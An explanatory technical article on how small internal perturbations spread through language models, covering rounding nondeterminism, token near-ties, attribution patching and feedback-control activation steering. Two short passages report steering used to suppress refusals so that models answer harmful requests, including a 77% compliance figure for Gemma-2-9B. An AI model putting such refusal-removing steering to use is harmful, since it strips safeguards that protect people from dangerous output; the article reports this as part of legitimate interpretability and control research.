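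Self-repair makes it harder to predict the effect of an intervention from a component's normal role. Suppose an attention head adds 10 points to the score of the right answer. If later layers restore 6 points after someone removes the head, the score falls by only 4. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, unlike the recovery in *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), where a steered model gets back on topic as it writes.

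*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that later layers only partly repair changes to a few dimensions closely tied to the prediction. In an early layer, randomizing about four such dimensions changed the next-token probabilities no more than halving the values in thousands of others did. Modest changes to many dimensions can thus have a large combined effect.

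### How plateaus fit with a proportional response

The proportional response that Jaca and colleagues found for very small perturbations is compatible with plateaus, because a plateau requires only a low slope, and a response with a low slope can still be proportional. In the ten toy layers above, a starting deviation of 0.001 ends as 0.000006, and one of 0.002 ends as 0.000012. The effect doubles, but both values look like zero on a plot from 0 to 1.

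The experiments also used perturbations of different sizes. Jaca and colleagues used perturbations close to the limit of 16-bit precision. Janiak and colleagues used steps of about 2% of the distance between two real activations, and the jump came only after many steps.

The scales also differ. Jaca and colleagues measured the length of the change itself, while a plateau plot shows the change as a share of the distance between two outputs. Suppose two activations are 1 unit apart early in the model and their outputs are 100 units apart. A 1% blend is then a perturbation of length 0.01. If it moves the output by 0.1 units, the layers have stretched the perturbation tenfold, but on the plot the output has moved only 0.1% of the way to the other output. The same measurement can therefore show both amplification and a plateau.

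*How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measures where proportionality ends in three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector, by comparing their responses with the predictions of their Jacobians. The median response was off by 10% at between 0.07 and 0.40 gray levels, less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Beyond this range, the median response first grew faster than predicted, then more slowly. Leaving a plateau would produce the same pattern, because the slope rises at the boundary and falls beyond it.

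Responses fell short of the prediction along the most sensitive directions and exceeded it along less sensitive ones. If language models behave similarly, the directions in which tiny changes have the largest effect may not be the best ones for a strong steering vector.

A Jacobian measured on a plateau can also badly underestimate the effect of an intervention strong enough to leave the plateau. In the toy layers, the slope at A is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. Based on that slope, moving 60% of the way to B should shift the output by less than 0.4% of the distance, but the actual shift is 91%.

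## How can a tiny difference change a whole generated text?

A tiny internal difference between two runs of a model can have no effect on the generated text for many tokens. Then, at a step where two candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores, the difference changes which one scores higher. After that, the two runs continue from different texts.

### One near-tie

A model gives each candidate token a score called a logit. Suppose the two highest logits at some step are 5.000 and 4.998. If there were no other candidates, the probabilities would be 50.05% and 49.95%, and greedy decoding would pick the first token. A perturbation that lowers the first logit by 0.0005 and raises the second by the same amount shrinks the gap from 0.002 to 0.001, so greedy decoding still picks the first token. If both logits shift by 0.0015 instead, the gap becomes −0.001 and it picks the second. The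 choice between two candidates flips when the perturbation reduces the gap by more than its original size.

If both runs choose the same token, they start the next step with the same vector, because the model looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table. The difference then survives only in the stored activations of earlier tokens, which attention reads at every later step. If the runs choose different tokens, the new embeddings can differ as much as those of any two words, and they affect every later step. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the two texts diverge permanently after a flipped token, so comparing them position by position no longer isolates the original disturbance.

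### How two runs separate

Jaca and colleagues observed this pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They added a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings and generated text greedily from both the original and the perturbed prompt. They compared the last layer's vectors for the two runs, token by token.

At first, the two runs in each pair chose the same tokens, and the distance between their vectors sometimes shrank, which gives a negative finite-time exponent. When the runs first chose different tokens, the distance jumped and soon levelled off. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. Exponential curves generally fitted the distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens before the runs first differed. When they compared the meaning of whole sentences instead, the separation looked more gradual.

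They also limited attention to the most recent w tokens and measured how the first-divergence time changed:

- With w = 1, each token could attend only to itself. The perturbation had no route to later tokens, and the texts never diverged.
- With very small windows, the texts diverged almost at once.
- With intermediate windows, they never diverged. Identical new tokens filled the window before a flip occurred, and the perturbed prompt dropped out of view.
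- With large windows, the prompt stayed in view and the texts diverged after a delay.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the chaotic growth. Their experiment shows that attention carries the perturbation, but the results for intermediate windows are hard to reconcile with steady growth. When the prompt dropped out of view, the activations of the new tokens probably still held traces of the perturbation, since those tokens had attended to the prompt. If small differences kept growing, these traces should eventually have flipped a token, unless rounding erased them. Rounding may well have contributed, because the perturbations were close to the limit of 16-bit precision. The experiments on generated text also used only one model.

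### Is a jump at a discrete choice chaos?

Jaca and colleagues argue that the jumps fit the usual picture of a chaotic system with discrete states, where nearby paths stay close in some regions and separate quickly in others. They add that the last layer's vectors follow a path that nearly repeats itself for short stretches and has an estimated dimension far below 1,536, the number of entries in each vector. Both features occur in well-known chaotic systems. However, the estimate depended on how they measured distance, and they treat it only as a sign of structure.

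The strict definition of chaos is harder to meet, because a Lyapunov exponent describes differences that can start arbitrarily small. If a text of a given length is generated greedily in exact arithmetic, with no exact ties, there is a smallest gap between the top two scores at any step, and a small enough perturbation can't change any of the choices. The text is therefore a step function of the prompt's embeddings. It is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the ties, so its slope doesn't show how often it jumps.

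A hidden difference that never grows will also flip a token once it meets a small enough gap. We can tell this apart from exponential growth by starting with a smaller difference. If differences grow at a rate λ per token, the prediction-horizon formula implies that making the starting difference 1,000 times smaller delays the split by ln(1,000)/λ tokens, or 69 tokens for λ = 0.1. If differences stay the same size, the average wait becomes about 1,000 times longer, because small enough gaps are about 1,000 times rarer.

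### Rounding as a natural perturbation

Rounding constantly introduces small, unintended perturbations into a language model's calculations. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no value between 1 and 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds each small number to 1 in turn, both are rounded away and the total is 1.

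Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides long sums differently depending on the batch's size. The other requests on the server can therefore change the rounding in a user's own request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by Thinking Machines Lab, identified this as the main reason identical requests get different outputs at temperature zero. In its test, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions. According to Suiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the completions all matched for the first 102 tokens.

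The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention to do this, and all the completions became identical, though generation was somewhat slower. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this method.

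A quick test can easily miss the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, alone and in four kinds of batch. The output changed only in the batch of eight, starting at token 58. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that one small model gave exactly the same gaps on 512-token texts at every batch size they tried. On 384-token texts, more than half of the gaps changed in batches of 8 and 16, but none changed in batches of 32.

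### Waiting for a small gap

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also measured how much batching changes the gap between the two highest logits. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on fixed texts, alone and in batches of 32, in three number formats: bfloat16, float16 and the 32-bit float32. Float16 keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16, and float32 keeps 13 more than float16.

| Format | Typical change in the gap | Flips in 32,640 steps |
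|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.084 | 320 |
| float16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| float32 | 0.000012 | 0 |

Going from bfloat16 to float16 made the disturbance eight times smaller and flips seven times rarer. This is close to what we would expect if the disturbance stayed the same size throughout a text and caused a flip only where the gap was small enough. The disturbance also hardly depended on how much text came before. It was about 5% larger at the latest positions in the fixed texts than at the earliest, and 18% larger during generation. By contrast, an error growing exponentially with an exponent of 0.1 per token would become 22,000 times larger within 100 tokens.

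Results from longer texts also fit a disturbance of constant size better than one that grows exponentially. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding on the MATH500 problems in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The texts diverged on over 90% of the problems in bfloat16, but on only 2.2% in float32. In the small model above, float32 made the disturbance about 6,900 times smaller. If the disturbance grew exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, that reduction would delay divergence by only about 88 tokens, which would hardly matter in reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens.

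This doesn't rule out slower growth, or growth in only some texts, but it does suggest that rounding errors make texts diverge mainly because near-ties are common, not because the errors have grown for a long time. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* by comparing bfloat16 with float16. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the error that had built up over 22 layers was no larger at steps where the chosen token flipped than at steps where it didn't. The gap between the top two tokens did differ, with a median of about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed.

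In 30 of the 59 outputs that diverged, the two leading logits were exactly tied in bfloat16. Logits of 5.000 and 4.998, for example, would both round to 5 because bfloat16 values near 5 are about 0.03 apart. Float16 would round them to different values, 5.000 and 4.996.

### When can rounding not flip a token?

If rounding changes each logit by at most e, it cannot flip a choice between tokens whose logits differ by more than 2e. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives worst-case limits on the rounding error of a transformer's layers, before the logits are computed. The limits depend on the size of the weights and on how fast the residual stream grows. Scaling up the weights that write to the stream need not increase the relative error, because the stream may grow in proportion. Tests with GPT-2 supported this.

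Worst-case limits are cautious because they allow for errors that all push in the same direction. In one float16 run by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 flips occurred at gaps below 0.05, and only 4.3% of the steps had gaps that small. They also trained a model to widen its gaps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the share of outputs that changed with batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

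Islam and colleagues sort the responses they measured into three regimes by perturbation size. In the constant regime, rounding erases the perturbation and the final hidden state stays identical to the last digit. For Llama 3.1 8B in float32, this held up to a size of about 10^−10 on average, and the limit was similar along directions with very different gains. Larger perturbations produce the two responses described earlier, first the erratic jumps (the chaotic regime) and then, at still larger sizes, the response that broadly follows the Jacobian (the signal-dominated regime).

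The coarser the number format, the larger the perturbations at which the boundaries fall, but the overall pattern remains. The middle regime is chaotic only in a loose sense, because its erratic jumps come from rounding and would disappear in an exact calculation. A truly chaotic system stays chaotic however precisely we compute it.

### Removing the discrete choice

Lyapunov exponents are well defined in the loop that Jones studied, which feeds back an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

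F(x) = Σ p_t(x) · e_t

Here x is the vector fed in, e_t is the embedding of token t, and p_t(x) is the probability the model assigns to t as the next token. At each step, the new vector replaces x after the same fixed prompt, so the input never gets longer. The state is a single vector, with 896 numbers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it stays within a bounded region. The update rule is smooth and stays the same at every step. Under these conditions, a classical theorem guarantees that the exponents exist for typical long runs.

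The loop's sensitivity depends partly on how strongly the layers respond to x and partly on how closely the tokens compete. For two candidates with probabilities p and 1 − p, the strength of the competition is

p(1 − p)/T

multiplied by the squared distance between their embeddings. T is the temperature, which divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. For logits of 5.000 and 4.998, the expression is 0.25 at T = 1, 25 at T = 0.01 and 105 at T = 0.001, but only 0.00002 at T = 0.0001, where the first token takes almost all the probability. As the temperature falls, the steep response occurs only at ever closer ties. At zero temperature it becomes the jump of greedy decoding.

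Jones found three kinds of behaviour:

- **Stable.** At high enough temperatures, the loop always settles on the same vector, wherever it starts. Jones proved this, though the proof covers only temperatures over a thousand times higher than any at which he saw chaos without steering.
- **Periodic.** The loop settles into a cycle, such as one whose most probable tokens read "is it is it". Different starting points can lead to different cycles.
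- **Chaotic.** The loop never settles, and small differences grow. One such loop alternated irregularly between paragraphs beginning "The question" and "The existence".

In long runs without steering, chaos appeared at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, though some temperatures in that range produced periodic behaviour. In one set of runs with steering, the median exponent of the chaotic loops was 0.30 per step. At that rate, an error of 10^−16 grows to 1 in about 120 steps.

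### How steering changes the loop

Jones added the steering vectors at a middle layer, each at most 12% as long as a typical activation there. Whether steering made the loop chaotic depended little on the vector's meaning. A vector representing philosophy made the loop chaotic in 6.8% of the combinations of strength and temperature, and three random vectors of the same length did so in 7.6% to 12.5%. The vector's direction did affect which texts the loop produced.

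The extra sensitivity came mainly from competition between tokens. Jones compared chaotic loops with almost unsteered ones at the same temperature. Relative differences grew almost equally through the layers in both, but from the final hidden state to the averaged embedding they grew about 13 times more per step in the chaotic loops. So a steering vector can make generation more sensitive by moving the model towards near-ties between tokens, even if the layers amplify differences no more than before. A Jacobian of the layers alone would not include this effect.

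### Changing only the batch layout

Jones tested how rounding affects loops with continuous feedback by running each loop in 64-bit arithmetic with two different batch layouts. In 190 of the 192 chaotic loops, the two runs drifted more than 1% apart, close to the step that the exponent predicted. In 182 of the 192 periodic loops, they stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps. When the batch layout stayed the same, the runs were identical to the last digit. In Llama-3.3-70B, too, all 24 chaotic loops separated and none of the 24 periodic ones did.

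This is exponential growth, which the evidence from ordinary text did not show. The loop feeds the small difference back into the model at every step, whereas ordinary decoding replaces it with an exact embedding as long as the token stays the same. Numerical precision also matters, because in bfloat16 nearly all the runs, including the periodic ones, diverged within one or two steps.

### Different words and different answers

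A changed text may still give the same answer, because tokens with nearly equal probabilities are often both reasonable wordings. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

On programming problems, the wording can vary a lot without changing the outcome. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs while running in bfloat16 and in float16. Only 26.2% of the programs were identical token for token, but 97.6% had the same result when run against the tests. The model solved about half of the problems, so the results didn't match just because it always failed. On the math problems in GSM8K, though, 19% of its answers were right in one format and wrong in the other.

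The overall score may stay about the same even when many answers change. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares repeated runs with the same instruction. Up to 9.8% of GSM8K results flipped between two runs, but accuracy stayed between 61.0% and 64.3% because many flips cancelled out. On classification tasks, where answers are short, at most 1.5% of results flipped.

Results are less reproducible when a model reasons at length. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16, and zero in float32. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On the much larger MATH500, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was about one point.

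Jones also tested how often a change of batch layout altered answers on GSM8K. With ordinary greedy reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B gave a different answer to 2.3% of the problems. With Soft Thinking, which feeds back averaged embeddings, 21% of the answers changed, although only 6.2% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The averaging may not be the cause, because feeding back only the most probable token in the same procedure changed 17.6% of the answers.

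Three larger or more specialized reasoning models changed between 10% and 29% of their answers, depending on the model and on whether it used Soft Thinking or ordinary sampling. But in 290 of the 293 changes, at least one run had reached a length limit. When both runs finished within the limits, only 3 of 480 answers changed with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with sampling. Raising the limit alone did not eliminate the changes in a follow-up, where one of the models still changed 8.6% of its answers with Soft Thinking and 17.2% with sampling.

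## Can a linear model of the layers predict and guide interventions?

Within a single forward pass, a linear model can often predict what a small intervention will do. Its predictions become less reliable as the intervention grows, so control depends on how large an intervention can be before they fail, and whether the errors can be corrected.

The simplest linear model uses only a gradient. Let F be a number read from the model's output, such as the difference between the logits of two answers. If an intervention adds δ to an activation x, the first-order estimate of its effect is

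F(x + δ) − F(x) ≈ ∇F · δ

The gradient ∇F lists how fast F changes with each entry of the activation. One backward pass, as used in training, gives the gradients for all activations at once. The leading term of the linear estimate's error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the intervention and H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the error grows roughly with the square of the intervention's size. Suppose a steering vector at strength 1 has an estimated effect of 0.10 and an error of 0.01. At strength 5 the estimate is 0.50 and the error is about 0.25, and at strength 10 the estimate is 1.00 and the error is about as large.

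### Attribution patching

Researchers use this linear estimate to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. The exact method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and measures the change in the output. It needs a separate run for every component, and a single layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient. These changes are as large as the differences between two real prompts, so comparing the two methods shows how accurate the linear estimate is when changes are not tiny.

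Early results were poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that linear estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects of connections between components, and that the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

One known cause is attention, whose weights level off near zero and one. The gradient there is nearly zero, even if a larger change in the score would matter. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large once its score rises by about ln(1/α). For example, a weight of 0.001 rises to about 0.5 when its score rises by 6.9, but extrapolating from the gradient gives only 0.008. *AtP* (2024) proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the rest of the model, which recovers many of the missed effects.

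This problem may matter more for some interventions than for others. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a whole activation. It also found that directions learned by optimization had unintended effects, which came largely through attention. The effects of an optimized steering vector may therefore be harder to predict than those of replacing an activation.

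Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They then added the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass. In another version, they split the intervention into five smaller steps and applied the correction at each. The table gives the remaining error for some combinations.

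| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the correction overshot because the intervention was so large that the curvature at its starting point poorly predicted the rest of the path. The factual task is harder to explain, because five steps should shrink the upper bound on the remaining error 25-fold, but the error hardly changed. The response may change abruptly somewhere along the path, as it does at the edge of an activation plateau, or the error may have another source.

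Most of the error came from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network differed from the neuron's own curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When Zhang and Wang used the neuron's own curvature for the correction, the error exceeded 750%. An engineer therefore can't judge whether an estimate is safe by looking only at the component where they intervene.

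The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate is a better warning sign. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. In GPT-2, the gradient underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. The ratio for that head was 1.32, so the test would have flagged it.

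The errors also follow patterns. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in one GPT-2 example, and that each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, they measured some attention heads exactly on a few prompts and used the results to correct the average effects on new ones. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But the same method increased the error by 52% when one of these models had to choose a name. Still, if the layers responded chaotically to changes of this size, errors on earlier prompts would be little use for correcting later ones.

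### A 32-dimensional model of depth

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, went beyond a single gradient and built a small linear model of the layers themselves. In GPT-2 Large, the residual stream has 1,280 numbers per token, and their model keeps track of 32. They fitted it in four steps:

1. For each layer, take the average last-token vectors for two classes of prompt, such as toxic and harmless ones. The difference, scaled to length one, is the concept direction.
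2. Run a prompt unchanged and record the last token's vector at every layer.
3. Hold the other tokens fixed and measure how each layer responds to small changes in that vector.
4. Keep 32 directions per layer. One is the concept direction, and the other 31 are directions into which the layers turn injected concept vectors, averaged over 128 prompts.

Each layer's Jacobian then shrinks from 1.6 million entries to 1,024. Multiplying these small matrices from the injection layer to the last layer predicts the gain, which is how far the final vector moves along its own concept direction per unit injected.

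Nettasinghe and Joseph tested the predictions by adding and subtracting 0.1 times the concept direction at each layer, on prompts they had not used for fitting. They compared the predicted and measured gains across layers for ten classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony.

| Model | Mean rank correlation | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
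| GPT-2 Large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2 Large, the small model reproduced almost the whole curve. The best layer for steering depended on the task. For some tasks the gain kept rising towards the last layers, while for others it was high across a broad range of middle and late layers.

The reduced model only has to follow one direction injected at each of 36 layers, and Nettasinghe and Joseph chose the 32 directions for that purpose, so the small number is less surprising than it looks. The other 1,248 directions may still matter for other purposes. A backward pass would also give the gains for any one prompt without a reduced model. The more interesting finding is that gains fitted on one set of prompts predicted the average gains on another.

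Holding the other tokens fixed does not reduce accuracy in this test, because earlier tokens in GPT-2 cannot attend to the last one. However, the test excludes the common practice of adding a steering vector at every token, as well as any effect on later tokens. The injections were also small, with a length of at most 0.5, and the test measured their effect at the last layer instead of rating generated text. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and most of the improvement with size came between the medium and large versions. It is unknown whether that improvement continues in current models.

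### Dividing an intervention among layers

The predicted gains also show how to divide an intervention among the layers. If h_k is the gain at layer k and u_k the strength injected there, the total shift is the sum of h_k · u_k. Nettasinghe and Joseph define energy as the sum of the squared strengths. For a given shift, the energy is lowest when each strength is proportional to the gain at its layer.

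Suppose three layers have gains of 1, 1 and 4, and the target shift is 18. Injection strengths of 1, 1 and 4 produce this shift with an energy of 18. Equal strengths of 3 use an energy of 27, and injecting only at the first layer uses 324.

In GPT-2 Large, injecting equally at all layers often took two to five times as much energy as the planned schedule, and injecting only at the last layer frequently took about ten times as much. In an exactly linear system, the planned schedule always takes the least energy, and the size of the saving depends only on how uneven the gains are. The test in the full model showed that simultaneous injections at many layers did not interfere with each other enough to undo this saving, at least for small shifts. A low-energy schedule can still damage the text considerably, because the same injection is a larger relative change where the residual stream has a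 small norm.

### Three terms of a feedback controller

A fixed plan cannot correct its own errors. Feedback control can, and it can hold even a chaotic system near a target if the corrections come often enough. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, applied the standard industrial version to the layers of a language model, in work published at ICLR 2026. They define the error r(k) as the average activation at layer k for prompts with the desired behaviour, minus the average for prompts without it. The steering vector is

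u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · Σ_(j<k) r(j) + K_d · (r(k) − r(k−1))

Each of the three constants sets the weight of one term. The proportional term, weighted by K_p, responds to the current error. Nguyen and colleagues show that several common steering methods amount to using this term alone.

A controller that removes a fixed fraction of the error at each layer can't eliminate it if every layer adds a constant amount. Suppose the error is a single number, each layer passes it on and adds 0.1, and the controller removes half of it each time. An error of 1 falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, then levels off at 0.2, where the controller removes 0.1 and the next layer adds 0.1.

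The integral term, with K_i, adds up past errors, so its push keeps growing until the remaining error is gone. With K_i = 0.1, the error in this example goes to zero, but it first overshoots to −0.16 at the seventh layer and stays within 0.01 of zero only from the fifteenth layer on. That is more than half the 26 layers of a model such as Gemma-2-2B. The derivative term, with K_d, responds to the change in the error since the previous layer. It is meant to weaken the push when the error is already falling fast, which should reduce the overshoot.

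Nguyen and colleagues had two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. A classifier rated 4.17% of Gemma-2-2B's continuations as toxic without steering and 0.51% with the controller. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. The closest method with only a proportional term reached 0.68% and 1.21%, so the extra terms brought a modest gain, comparable to the variation between runs. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. In a second test, which used steering to make five models answer harmful requests they normally refuse, the controller succeeded 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points more often than ordinary steering vectors.

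This is feedback only in a limited sense. Nguyen and colleagues compute the vectors in advance from errors averaged over training prompts, so the running model receives the same vectors regardless of its activations. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, therefore describe the method as effectively open-loop, meaning that it does not react to the current state.

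### Planning the corrections backwards

Skifstad and colleagues built a controller that reacts to how strongly the last token's vector z_k expresses a concept at layer k. It measures this strength by projecting z_k onto the concept direction v_k. The target strength β_k is a chosen multiple of the average difference between two sets of prompts.

To decide how to respond to a gap, they use the linear-quadratic regulator, a classic method from control engineering. It treats the layers as linear and minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared interventions. Skifstad and colleagues compute each layer's Jacobian A_k once, at an average activation for the desired behaviour. They then work backwards from the last layer with the Riccati recursion:

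K_k = (S_(k+1) + R)^(−1) · S_(k+1) · A_k

S_k = Q + A_kᵀ · S_(k+1) · (A_k − K_k)

Q is the penalty on deviations, and R is the penalty on interventions. S_k gives the total future penalty from a deviation at layer k, so it has to be calculated backward from the last layer. K_k determines how to correct the deviation.

If every layer doubles a single number and both penalties equal 1, the controller's final correction subtracts 1 for each unit of deviation, leaving 1 instead of 2. Many layers earlier, it subtracts about 1.62, leaving 0.38, because an uncorrected deviation would keep doubling. If every layer halved the number instead, the controller would subtract only about 0.27. The controller therefore intervenes more strongly when later layers would amplify an error than when they would shrink it.

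While the model runs, the controller adds

u_k = (β_k − v_k · z_k) · K_k v_k

at each layer, and it does so again for every generated token. The matrices K_k stay the same, but the size of the correction depends on the measured gap. On Llama 3 8B, this slowed generation from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

Skifstad and colleagues also tested a simple PID controller to see what the Jacobians contribute. This controller measures the same gap online but does not account for how the layers will transform its corrections. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

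| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector | PID vectors of Nguyen and colleagues | Online PID | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.16 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The fixed vector did nearly as well on Qwen2.5-14B, but it lowered all three models' MMLU scores by about 18 points. The linear-quadratic controller changed those scores by about one point. The PID vectors that Nguyen and colleagues compute in advance did not reduce toxicity on Qwen2.5-14B, so their advantage does not seem to hold for every model.

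The linear-quadratic controller also worked on larger models, reducing toxicity from 3.72% to 0.22% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 5.64% to 1.12% in Llama 3.1 70B. On a test of common misconceptions, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85, though MMLU fell from 83 to 75. The side effects were sometimes worse in small models. In Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 9 to 22.

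It is less clear that the Jacobians cause the improvement. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, the online PID controller reduced toxicity more at low strengths, while the linear-quadratic one kept the text coherent at higher strengths. Equal nominal strengths aren't comparable, because the linear-quadratic controller is designed to allow some deviation to keep its interventions small, so it is fairer to compare outcomes. On Llama 3 8B, the linear-quadratic controller reduced toxic text to 1.3% with 55% distinct word pairs, compared with 2.7% and 54% for online PID. On Gemma-2-2B, online PID did better on both measures, with 0.4% and 58% against 1.0% and 56%.

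Reaching an internal target also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B away from refusing harmful requests, it stopped refusing altogether, but only 14% of its answers complied, and the rest avoided the request in other ways. Correcting every token instead of only the last raised compliance to 77%. The intervention followed the linear plan well enough to remove refusals, but the measured direction did not fully represent the behaviour the researchers wanted.

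### Do similar Jacobians rule out chaos within a pass?

Using one Jacobian per layer for all prompts makes sense only if a layer responds similarly to different activations. Skifstad and colleagues tested this by computing Jacobians at 50 activations in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and comparing them in pairs. The similarity score is 1 if the two Jacobians' most strongly stretched output directions coincide and have the same relative gains. It reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle, where it was around 0.5 even for prompts on the same topic. Three other models gave similar results.

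At first sight, this is strong evidence against chaos, which needs a response that changes from place to place.

But the score ignores the changes that matter most: those in the overall size of the gain, its sign, and the input directions that produce the stretched outputs. Two Jacobians that map the same steering vector to opposite outputs can score a perfect 1. The chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x) would score 1 for almost every pair of points, because its output is a single number and so has only one direction. A high score therefore doesn't rule out chaos, although a low one would have suggested that a linear controller would work poorly.

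The controller's success is also indirect evidence for the linear model, because feedback corrects some of the errors of a poor model, and the online PID controller did fairly well with no Jacobians at all. Skifstad and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the activations can stray from a reference path, and ten test runs stayed within it. But they estimated its constants from the largest errors they had observed, so it guarantees nothing for new prompts. With unusual prompts, such as Japanese text steered towards a path recorded on code, the limit became looser, though tracking remained stable.

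The gains that Nettasinghe and Joseph measured are more informative on this point because they include the sign and size of the response to a particular vector. If the sign had varied erratically with the activation, the average gains on one set of prompts would have been poor predictors of those on another. Still, an average can hide a minority of prompts on which the vector has the opposite effect.

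## What do successful steering experiments show?

Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream can change a model's behaviour in the same direction on many prompts, often with little damage to the rest of its output. This would hardly be possible if the layers responded to such vectors as erratically as a chaotic map. However, most of the evidence comes from averages over short answers, and the largest model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters.

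### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. The engineer runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the second average from the first:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers. Two cheerful texts give (2, 1, 5) and (4, 3, 1), and two neutral ones give (1, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 2). The averages are (3, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 3), so the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is (2, 0, 0). The second and third numbers vary for reasons unrelated to cheerfulness, and this variation averages out. Using only the first text from each set would give (1, −1, 1), which also changes the second and third numbers.

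The engineer steers by adding s · v at the same layer, where s is the steering strength. At s = 1.5, the activation (1, 4, 2) becomes (4, 4, 2). At s = −1, it becomes (−1, 4, 2), which should make the text less cheerful.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding a vector about weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Steering had a smaller effect on toxicity, lowering the average score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3.

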